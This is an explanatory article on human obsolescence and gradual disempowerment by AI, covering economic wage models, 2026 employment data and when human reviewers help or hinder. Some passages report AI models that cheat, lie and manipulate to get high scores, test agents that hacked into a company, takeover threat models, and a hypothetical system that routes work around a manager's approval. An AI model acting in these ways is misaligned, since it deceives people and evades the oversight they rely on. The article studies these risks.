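# Human obsolescence as an economic and political risk: when people become a hindrance to goals that AI systems pursue

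## What would it mean for people to become obsolete, or a hindrance?

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence means that an economy or a state can function without people's work and decisions. Firms and governments depend on people, which is partly why firms pay them and governments listen to them. If that dependence ended, people might lose their incomes, then their political influence and finally their safety, even if no machine rebelled.

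Many versions of the argument assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a technology able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. Whether this technology would make people obsolete also depends on compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, because a program that could do any job still could not do every job at once on a limited stock of chips.

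### Replaceable, unneeded, in the way

The manager of a glass bottle factory can illustrate the differences between three conditions that writers on the subject often confuse. She decides how many bottles to make, which orders go out first and when to stop a furnace for repair.

A worker is replaceable once a software system can make the decisions in her job as well as she can. Her employer may still keep her because the system costs more than her salary, customers want to telephone a person, or the law requires one. She may also do better work with the system than it does alone, in which case a sensible employer keeps both. Whether she could earn a living elsewhere if she lost the job is a separate question about wages.

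A factory manager is unneeded when output no longer depends on her. If she left for a month, the factory would ship just as many good bottles. She may still be at her desk, and David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, expects a long period of this. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* quotes his forecast that more and more of a person's job "will consist of accepting suggestions" from AI assistants. Formally, such a manager is a human in the loop, a person who must approve or correct an automated decision before it takes effect, but if she approves everything, she has no influence on the outcome.

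A worker is a hindrance when the measured result improves when she leaves. She may take a day to approve a schedule that an AI system would revise every hour, overrule good schedules more often than bad ones, or cost more to employ than her work adds.

Let *H* be the result with the manager alone, *M* the result with the system alone, and *T* the result with both, all after costs. She is replaceable if *M* ≥ *H*, unneeded if *T* = *M*, and a hindrance if *T* < *M*. *T* can exceed both *H* and *M* even when *M* is much larger than *H*, so a machine that outperforms people does not necessarily make them useless. Once the owner counts her salary as a cost, she is unneeded only if what she adds exactly covers her pay. If she adds nothing, her pay lowers profit and makes her a hindrance, with no change in her work or in the machine.

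Whether a person is a hindrance depends largely on what is measured. A manager who halts a bottling line because a worker might get burned lowers the result if the owner counts only bottles, but may raise it if the owner also counts injuries. A measurable target that stands in for what people want is called a proxy, and a person can obstruct the proxy while serving what people want. People would become obsolete across the economy, rather than in one factory, only if a great many workplaces stopped needing them and no new human work offset the loss.

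One small trial suggests how far an AI manager stood from *T* = *M* in 2026. Andon Labs, an American start-up, put Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in charge of a shop with human staff. Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* ("An AI agent has fired a person for the first time") reports that one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The system was slow to notice, partly because the staff handbook it had written had dropped out of its limited working memory. After an Andon Labs employee told it to find the handbook, it proposed a formal warning. It moved to dismissal only after what the company's chief executive admitted was a leading question. The shop's funds fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, but that alone is weak evidence because a new shop can lose money under any manager. The handbook episode is stronger evidence, since a person's involvement plainly improved the decision.

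### Three kinds of AI-set goal

People can only be a hindrance to a goal, so "goal" also needs a careful definition. An AI-set goal is one that an AI system chose, or derived from a human instruction, and that no person approved in that form. This definition covers quite different kinds of goals.

In the simplest case, people hinder a subgoal that an AI system adopts to carry out its instructions. Suppose the owner of a bottle factory tells a system to cut the cost of each bottle. The system calculates that the furnace is idle mostly because of waits for the manager's approval, so it starts scheduling work to avoid waiting for her. Nobody asked it to do this, but it follows from the owner's instruction, and an overeager junior employee might have done the same. On a larger scale, Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution* asks whether AI agents that run a company to optimise its resources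 would choose machines over people, because machines don't tire or join unions.

Sometimes the goal belongs to the institution. A board might want market share, tie bonuses to it, and use software that pursues it more persistently than the staff did. If the board explicitly approved the target, it is a stretch to say the AI set the goal. That description fits when the system turns a vague ambition into a precise target that no director saw. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, locates much of the danger in cases like these, where systems that follow directions faithfully may advance proxies for success that do not quite match what is good for people.

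Finally, a system might come out of training with a goal that nobody gave it. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a key training technique behind ChatGPT, thinks this is already happening. In lectures presented in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who disclaim any special expertise in AI, disputes this description. It finds little evidence that AI agents act "of their own volition", even when agents under test at OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

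Part of this disagreement is about the word "want". A system with no inner life could still do harm if training gave it a tendency to chase scores, and the *Breakthrough Journal* article grants that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The disagreement matters less than one might expect for the argument about obsolescence, because that argument can start from subgoals and institutional targets alone.

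### Where the idea comes from

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler under a pen name. Butler wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected machines to rule people gently, as people rule horses and dogs, because machines needed people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. He recognised that this reason would no longer hold once machines could reproduce without help. The letter is partly a joke (it ends by demanding the destruction of every machine), but the idea that people are safe as long as they are necessary remains central to the subject.

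Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, also argued that a machine can escape people's control without being cleverer than them if it acts before they understand what it is doing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt an owner who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who cannot step in quickly had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He treated human slowness as a reason for caution, but a firm with fast competitors can treat it as a reason to remove people from the process.

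The word "obsolescence" is common in this debate largely because of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who wrote in 2023 of an "obsolescence regime". She created the blog *Planned Obsolescence* and wrote it mainly with the journalist Kelsey Piper. Its motto, according to its Ghost page, is "Thinking ahead to a future where AI decides everything". In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper wrote that developers should stop when the next model would be powerful enough "to obsolete humans entirely".

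### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement came two years later, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any AI seizing power. It does not assume a sudden jump in what AI can do. A version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

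Kulveit and colleagues make six claims. The first is that economies and governments are fairly well aligned with people. Alignment is how far a system does what people want, and they apply the word to institutions as well as to AI, without claiming that those institutions are just. Second, this alignment comes from deliberate human action and from the systems' dependence on human labour and thought. Third, systems that rely less on people will therefore be harder for people to steer, both deliberately and through their labour and thought. Fourth, where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will collect those rewards more efficiently. Fifth, problems in one system spread to others, since money can buy policies that make more money. Sixth, if the systems fall out of alignment together, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable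 to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mainly on a distinction between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is what people do on purpose, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control is the influence they have because institutions cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind matters more, and for the economy they cite two American figures. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. People make the goods, and their spending determines which goods are worth making. If they lost their wages, their influence as both workers and consumers would weaken, unless they had another source of money.

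This argument rests on history and incentives rather than experiments, and its central claim is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that implicit alignment is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". Their closest example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxes on its citizens' work.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of resources and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, which is more severe, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. The table summarizes the paper's claims about each system.

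| | Explicit control | Implicit control | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Boycotts, strikes, choosing what to buy | Firms need workers, whose pay becomes demand | Growth continues, mostly in service of AI operations | AI operations outbid people for land, energy and materials |
| State | Elections, public consultation | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order | Voting continues while AI systems draft and carry out most policy | The state works around people or shuts them out |
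| Culture | Criticism, education, moderation | Ideas that ruin their human hosts tend to die out with them | Human art thrives at the margins | Culture serves AI systems, and harmful ideologies can outlast their human followers |

People go from unneeded to a hindrance only in the absolute version. Kulveit and colleagues write that state systems might then bypass human input "as a source of error or delay". The relative version is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours concedes that some forms of it could look like a utopia, with contented people in a society that benevolent AI systems run well, and one objection it lists is that such a future might be nearly as good as any other. *Gradual Disempowerment* counters that even a comfortable humanity would have lost the power to direct resources to ends of its own choosing. Data will not settle whether that amounts to a catastrophe, because the dispute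 is about values.

### How this differs from a sudden takeover

The better-known fear is that AI systems with goals of their own will seize control. Christiano and Wiblin give the current case for it. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. A takeover requires AI systems to act together against people and win, but gradual disempowerment does not. In the 80,000 Hours account, the first firms and politicians to adopt AI succeed, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change course against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy.

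The two scenarios also call for different remedies. Making every AI system perfectly obedient would prevent a revolt, but firms would use obedient systems to replace their staff, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, suggests in its headline that the gradual version may be the hardest to stop. A gradual change could still happen quickly. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. At that pace, the two scenarios would be difficult to tell apart.

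Other writers doubt both. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that the harms of AI will resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. It warns that if this is right, drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse. 80,000 Hours considers the gradual risk potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is.

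### The argument as a chain

The strongest form of the argument has seven premises. If all of them must hold, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the argument has about a 21% chance of holding. At 95% each, the chance is about 70%. Fairly small disagreements about individual premises can therefore lead to very different judgments of the argument. The weaker conclusion that people lose their say but are never attacked does not need premise 6.

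1. AI systems become able to do nearly all paid work, at a price that leaves most people unable to live from their own.
2. In more and more decisions, a person in the loop makes the measured result worse.
3. Organisations respond by removing that person, because rivals who do so pull ahead, and they do it even where the measure leaves out something that people care about.
4. States that can raise revenue, fight and administer without their citizens come to serve them less, and elections and courts do not make up the difference.
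5. The goals that AI systems then pursue move away from what people want, whether as subgoals, as institutional proxies or as products of training.
6. AI systems, or institutions that run on them, act against people who block those goals.
7. People fail to notice in time, or notice and cannot agree on a response, and no safeguard holds.

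## Will human work still earn a living?

Premise 1 combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about pay, and the forecast about pay needs its own argument. Economists who model AGI assume the technology exists and ask what human work would then be worth. They mostly agree that wages would become a tiny share of national income, but they disagree about whether a wage would still buy food. Much of that disagreement is about land and energy.

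### A wage set by the price of compute

The clearest model is in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that people have learned how to do every kind of work with computers, that each kind takes a finite amount of compute, and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy computers need to control machines. In the model, even work that seems to need a human touch can be done with enough compute, though it takes a great deal. A patient might prefer a human therapist to a chatbot, but perhaps not to a system that matches the best therapists in the world and is available at any hour.

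In this model, some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows forever or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy, policing and science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays within bounds. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and judging court cases as examples, and suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

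A toy economy with invented numbers illustrates the model. Ten workers can each do one unit of planning or one unit of repair a day. Output is the square root of the product of planning and repair, so both are bottlenecks. A computer needs one unit of compute to do a unit of planning and four to do a unit of repair.

Without AI, five people plan, five people repair, and each earns 0.50. Suppose AI then learns to plan and has 100 units of compute for it. All ten people move to repair. Planning is now plentiful, so each repair adds much more to output, and pay rises to 1.58. Four units of compute, the amount AI would need to do one person's repair work, add only 0.63 in planning. So once AI learns to repair as well, the owners of compute will shift some of it to repair until a unit earns 0.25 in either use. Nobody will then pay a repairer more than 1.00, the price of the four units that could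 replace her.

| Stage | Output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| AI plans, 100 units of compute | 31.6 | 1.58 | 50% |
| AI plans and repairs, 100 units | 35 | 1.00 | 29% |
| AI plans and repairs, 10,000 units | 2,510 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

The same reasoning explains why AI takes over every bottleneck in the full model. If only people could do one kind of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while compute expanded all the other work. Its price would rise until it exceeded the cost of using compute, and someone would then switch to compute. The price of supplementary work does not rise this way, so some of it may stay human forever.

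In the long run, output therefore equals *p* × (*Q* + *C*) + *N*. Here *Q* is machine compute, *C* is the compute needed to replace everyone who competes with AI, *p* is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and *N* is the output of supplementary work that AI leaves to people. Before AGI, machines and workers multiply each other's output, so more machines make each worker more valuable, but after AGI their contributions only add up. A worker who competes with AI then earns *p* times the compute needed to do the most demanding task she can do.

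People whose skills are used in work that AI doesn't do earn less than it would cost to automate that work. Their low wages are the only reason it hasn't been automated, and if they earned more, automating it would be profitable.

Cheap computing does not by itself push wages to zero. If better software halved the compute that every task needs, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and the repairer in the toy economy would still earn 1.00. Her pay would fall if software reduced the compute needed for repair faster than the compute needed for planning. In an extended version of the model, AI also does scientific research, which keeps raising the output of each unit of compute. By the same formula, that would raise wages too.

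### A share that shrinks towards zero

In the toy economy, workers' share of income falls from 29% to 0.4% as compute grows a hundredfold, even though nobody's pay falls.

For the real world, Restrepo caps labour's share of income at *C* / (*Q* + *C*), where *C* now covers all human skills, and cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁷, 8 billion people have a combined capacity of 8 × 10²⁶. If machines' capacity, *Q*, were the same, labour could receive at most half of all income. If it were 10³⁰, the limit would be about 0.08%. Even the highest brain estimate, 10¹⁸, would raise that limit only to 0.8%.

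By an estimate that Restrepo also cites, the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations a second, so their capacity would have to grow 800,000-fold to match all human brains. That would take about 39 years if capacity doubled every two years, and reaching 10³⁰ operations a second would take another 21. These dates are rough, partly because a brain's speed is only a crude guide to how much computing power software would need to do a person's work. If software needed much less than a brain does, labour's share would shrink sooner.

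The paper's title comes from this result. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." In the toy economy, losing five of the ten workers halves output without AI, but lowers it by 0.2% with 10,000 units of compute.

### Would workers gain or lose?

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy puts people where they add most to output, so staying in the AGI economy must pay at least as well.

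The proof is sound on its assumptions, but it compares AGI with a world that has no automation, and today's workers are already somewhere in between. In the toy economy, full automation doubles pay from 0.50 to 1.00 if there was no AI before. It cuts pay by 37% if AI could already plan but not repair. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*, the published response to the paper, and consider a gain for workers "much less assured". They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that the owners of AI would keep paying workers the value their work adds if those owners became rich enough to dominate politics.

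Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, they adopt each new capability immediately, and people take a sudden pay cut when AI takes over their last remaining task.

Thompson and colleagues also question the growth of compute. Microprocessor performance improved 52% a year from 1994 to 2003 but only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018, although graphics chips, which do most AI work, have kept up better. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do, which estimated that employing people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. If they are right, most people alive today would spend their careers in the transition, and its disruptions would matter more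 to them than its outcome.

They also think Restrepo assumes more technology than he needs. For growth to stop depending on human labour, AI would not have to do every human task, only enough of them for output to expand without limit. For example, spectators may never pay to watch machines play sport, but the economy could grow without more athletes.

### Scarce land and the subsistence wage

The claim that workers cannot lose also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that it fails otherwise, because people in a zone without AGI would have to compete with the AGI economy for land, minerals and energy. Thompson and colleagues think limits on such resources are likely to matter, and give rare earth minerals as an example.

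Matthew Barnett builds a much bleaker forecast on the same point in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula from economics (the Cobb-Douglas production function), in which output depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

wage = *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ

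Because *a* is less than 1, the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful, unless more capital or better technology makes up for it. Barnett's central step is to count AGIs as labour.

Barnett's argument does not depend on particular exponents, but plausible ones show how far wages could fall. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, and AGIs multiply the supply of labour by 100 while factories, roads and railways stay as they are, the wage falls to 100⁻⁰·⁴, or about 16%, of its previous level. Something like this could happen if AGIs multiply faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett notes that doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job, whereas the world's supply of compute doubles every few years.

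Counting AI as capital would reverse the result. With 100 times as much capital and no extra labour, the wage would rise more than sixfold. Counting it this way is right for a tool that needs an operator but wrong for a system that can do the operator's job. Many arguments about AI and pay are about which description fits.

AGIs could also build factories, so Barnett next considers a case where labour and capital grow together but land does not. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital 0.3, multiplying both labour and capital by 100 lowers the wage to 100⁻⁰·¹, or about 63%, of its original level, a much gentler decline than before. With these exponents and no improvement in technology, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold for the wage to fall to a tenth.

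Better technology could outweigh this effect for a long time, and Barnett thinks it plausible that wages will hold up for many years after AGIs are in wide use. But he doubts that technology could outweigh it forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AGIs lowers wages.

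In an economy of people alone, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. AGIs remove that limit. Wages can then fall to the cost of running an AGI, which may need less energy than a person to do the same work. In Barnett's illustration, AGIs bid up the price of land until a worker cannot earn enough to buy the food that grows on it.

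Barnett guesses, in his own description, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is roughly 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125. These forecasts cover wages, not welfare. He is broadly optimistic because people might live well on investments, government payments or charity, though he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth to expropriation or violence.

Barnett and Restrepo largely agree about labour's share of income. When AGIs multiply labour by 100, people supply only 1% of it, and their share of national income drops from 60% to 0.6%. They disagree about whether anything besides compute and people stays scarce. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. It does rise in the example with fixed land, but human wages fall by over a third while land rents rise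 63-fold. Landowners gain and a tenant who lives on her wages is worse off, so who owns the land and the machines matters more than what people can earn by working.

### Wages can rise before they collapse

Current wages don't show which of these futures is coming, because automation can raise wages before lowering them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks all human tasks by how much compute they need and models automation as a rising threshold. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below the threshold. In this model, wages rise at first because machines make the economy more productive and people are still essential for the remaining tasks. Later, too many people compete for too few remaining tasks, and wages fall until a worker earns no more than a unit of capital that does the same work.

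Wages can fall abruptly before AI can do everything. In one of their examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and machines and people depend heavily on each other. Wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

Korinek and Suh also simulated four paths over time.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
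| Business as usual | A further 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and never all of them | They rise with output, at around 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, with a long tail left to people | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

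With the parameters that Korinek and Suh chose, the wage collapses from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds, and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. The wage in this model would also be 0.5 without any automation. The result is therefore consistent with Restrepo's claim that AGI leaves workers no worse off than they would be without automation, though that would be little comfort to people used to earning 1.4.

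Wages recover in the last scenario because investors eventually build enough capital to make labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and it can fall behind even if some tasks are always left to people. Scarce resources also hold wages down. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual.

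Societies could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as Korinek and Suh's examples of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Slower automation could also keep wages growing, but the loss of output would increase over time. Korinek later summarized the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) and concluded that economic policy has to be adaptive because they differ so starkly.

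### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists find this view too gloomy, because the theory of comparative advantage implies that people will always have something useful to do. A producer has a comparative advantage in whatever it can make by giving up the least other output, even if a rival is better at making everything. Smith (2024) applied the theory to AI in a much-debated blog post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he reposted with clarifications two years later.

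His main example is a doctor's appointment. An AI with a given amount of compute could provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor could provide one worth $200. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it on the patient would waste $1,000. The AI should therefore do the engineering and leave the patient to the doctor, even though it is better at her job. The argument works because the amount of AI is limited by the supply of chips, which human workers don't need.

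The doctor's comparative advantage in medicine doesn't guarantee her a living. Suppose five appointments with her are as good as one with the AI. Patients will then pay her at most a fifth of what the compute for an AI appointment costs. If that compute could earn $2,000 elsewhere, the limit is $400, so she can charge the full $200 that her appointment is worth. If compute becomes so plentiful that its next best use brings in $50, the limit falls to $10, and she can no longer live on what she earns.

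Smith anticipates this reply and argues that the next best use of compute would never lose that much value, because more AI makes an economy richer and increases its demand for AI, which raises the value of compute without limit. Restrepo's model supports only half of this argument. In it, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant above zero, and so does human pay. Pay keeps rising only if technology also keeps improving. Restrepo also points out that Ricardo's original theory requires only one of two trading partners to specialise. A partner as large as the AGI economy would make both goods and set their prices.

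Other critics make a similar point without a model. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory does not predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will collect the gains. Barnett's Epoch AI essay adds that anyone can find a job by accepting low enough pay. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail in a world of very strong AI.

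Defenders also point out that over the past three centuries, growing populations and better transport exposed low-skilled workers to competition from many millions of abler people, yet their pay rose. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because those human competitors needed food and housing, which limited how low a wage they would accept, and employers could not manufacture more of them.

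In the 2026 version of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith narrows his claim. He stresses that well-paid work for everyone is possible but not guaranteed, and that it depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy is not, because people need energy too. He thinks the real danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and gives the example of the Colorado River, where farms take most of the water and sometimes leave households short. Smith expects governments to prevent anything worse, and he favours laws that stop data centres from using too much energy and land. He also doubts that energy will be the main constraint on AI, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

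Smith, a well-known optimist, and Barnett, an often-quoted pessimist, both worry that AI could outbid people for land. Barnett expects this to happen in the long run, while Smith expects either the difficulty of making chips or the law to prevent it. Comparative advantage does not settle which of them is right.

### The job market in 2026

No economy has AGI yet, but payroll records show how employers have reacted to current AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do.

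They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. An index of 89 is 19% below one of 110, so the researchers report that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

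The AI employment gap for young workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a paper summary by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), suggests that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn through practice.

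This pattern may have other causes. When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reports. That explanation looks weaker now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work is another possible cause. Many jobs that people can do on a computer from home are also jobs that a language model can help with, so the data might look much the same if firms became reluctant to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with two measures of remote work, one of how feasible it is in each occupation and another from Lambert and Schindler. The gap persisted in these tests, and also when they excluded technology firms and computing jobs.

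Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much schooling an occupation requires. That could mean that something other than AI has hurt graduates, or that AI hurts them because their skills come from books. Some of the divergence between occupations also began before ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year, so at least the earliest part of the decline probably has another cause.

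The sample contains too many large firms and AI-exposed occupations to represent the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The link between the declines and the way people use AI is the best reason to think that AI has contributed. How much it has contributed is unknown, although estimates in the literature the paper reviews suggest that nearly half of American workers already use AI.

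Healthy total employment is not strong evidence against premise 1. Korinek and Suh's model also predicts good years before a collapse, and none of the models discussed here implies mass unemployment while people are still essential for many tasks. Falling pay among experienced workers in exposed occupations would be more worrying, because it would suggest that too many people were competing for the tasks AI had left them. In the payroll data so far, employers have adjusted by changing whom they hire, with little change in base pay.

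## When does keeping a person in the loop make the result worse?

Premise 2 concerns decisions rather than pay. A person in the loop can make the measured result worse by taking time or by replacing right answers with wrong ones. Delay and error need separate treatment because reducing one often increases the other. Reviewers miss more mistakes when they hurry, but they hold up the work if they check everything.

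### Delay

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours, including 5 hours for a manager's approval. Removing the approval would save only 5% of the time. Now suppose AI does the other 95 hours of work 50 times faster, in 1.9 hours, while the approval still takes 5. The whole job then takes 6.9 hours, and approval makes up 72% of it. Removing the approval would now make the job 3.6 times faster.

Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. If AI works *s* times faster than people, the job takes 5 + 95/*s* hours. Even with infinitely fast AI, the job would still take 5 hours, so the maximum speed-up is 20-fold.

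A five-hour delay matters a great deal when defending a computer network under attack, but hardly at all when designing a bridge. The AI can also start other jobs while the manager reads, but her working week then limits how many she can approve. At 5 hours each, she can approve 8 jobs in a 40-hour week, even if the AI produces 800.

A firm could keep her and ask her to read only one job in five. The average job would then take 2.9 hours, and the firm could send out 40 jobs a week, but it would also send out any errors in the jobs she didn't read.

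A software company ran into this problem after its chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reads before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

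The company coped mainly by letting more work bypass human reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even after adjustment for size.

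Engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. The lost reviews may have added little, or reversals may be too crude a measure of quality. He and colleagues warn that their data don't cover defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company's target, a count of merged pull requests, could not measure these problems either. The data come from one company with unusually large AI budgets, so other firms may have seen smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers.

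### Overriding a system that is usually right

A human reviewer can add errors by overriding correct answers. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right in 95% of cases. A reviewer overrides it in 10 cases out of 100, but the AI was wrong in only three of those ten. She corrects three answers and spoils seven, so accuracy falls to 91%.

This can happen even if she is competent. The AI makes five errors in 100 cases, so even if her ten overrides corrected all five, they would also make five right answers wrong, leaving accuracy unchanged. With two possible answers, anyone who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs is certain to lower accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that means overriding it in more than 2% of cases.

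The general condition is that overriding helps when the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the cases she overrides. With two possible answers, the AI must be wrong in more than half of them. With more answers, she may replace one wrong answer with another, so the bar is higher. Let *q* be the share of overrides in which the AI was wrong, and *r* the share of those in which her own answer is right. If each case has one right answer, overriding helps when

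*q* × *r* > 1 − *q*

If *r* is 70%, for example, *q* must be above 59%. Her accuracy on the other cases doesn't matter, so someone who is worse than the AI overall can still improve the result if she knows when to step in.

A reviewer who once improved the results can start to make them worse even if her own skill hasn't declined. Suppose there are again two possible answers, and she notices 80% of the AI's errors but wrongly rejects 5% of its right answers.

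| Accuracy of AI alone | Errors she corrects per 100 cases | Right answers she spoils per 100 cases | Accuracy of AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 92% |
| 95% | 4 | 4.75 | 94.25% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 94.85% |

She becomes a hindrance once the AI is right roughly 94% of the time. In practice, she might notice that the AI had improved and override it less.

Radiologists seem to do this. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first and only 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, but they took no longer on each scan and patient mortality did not change, so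 a person in the loop does not always cause a bottleneck.

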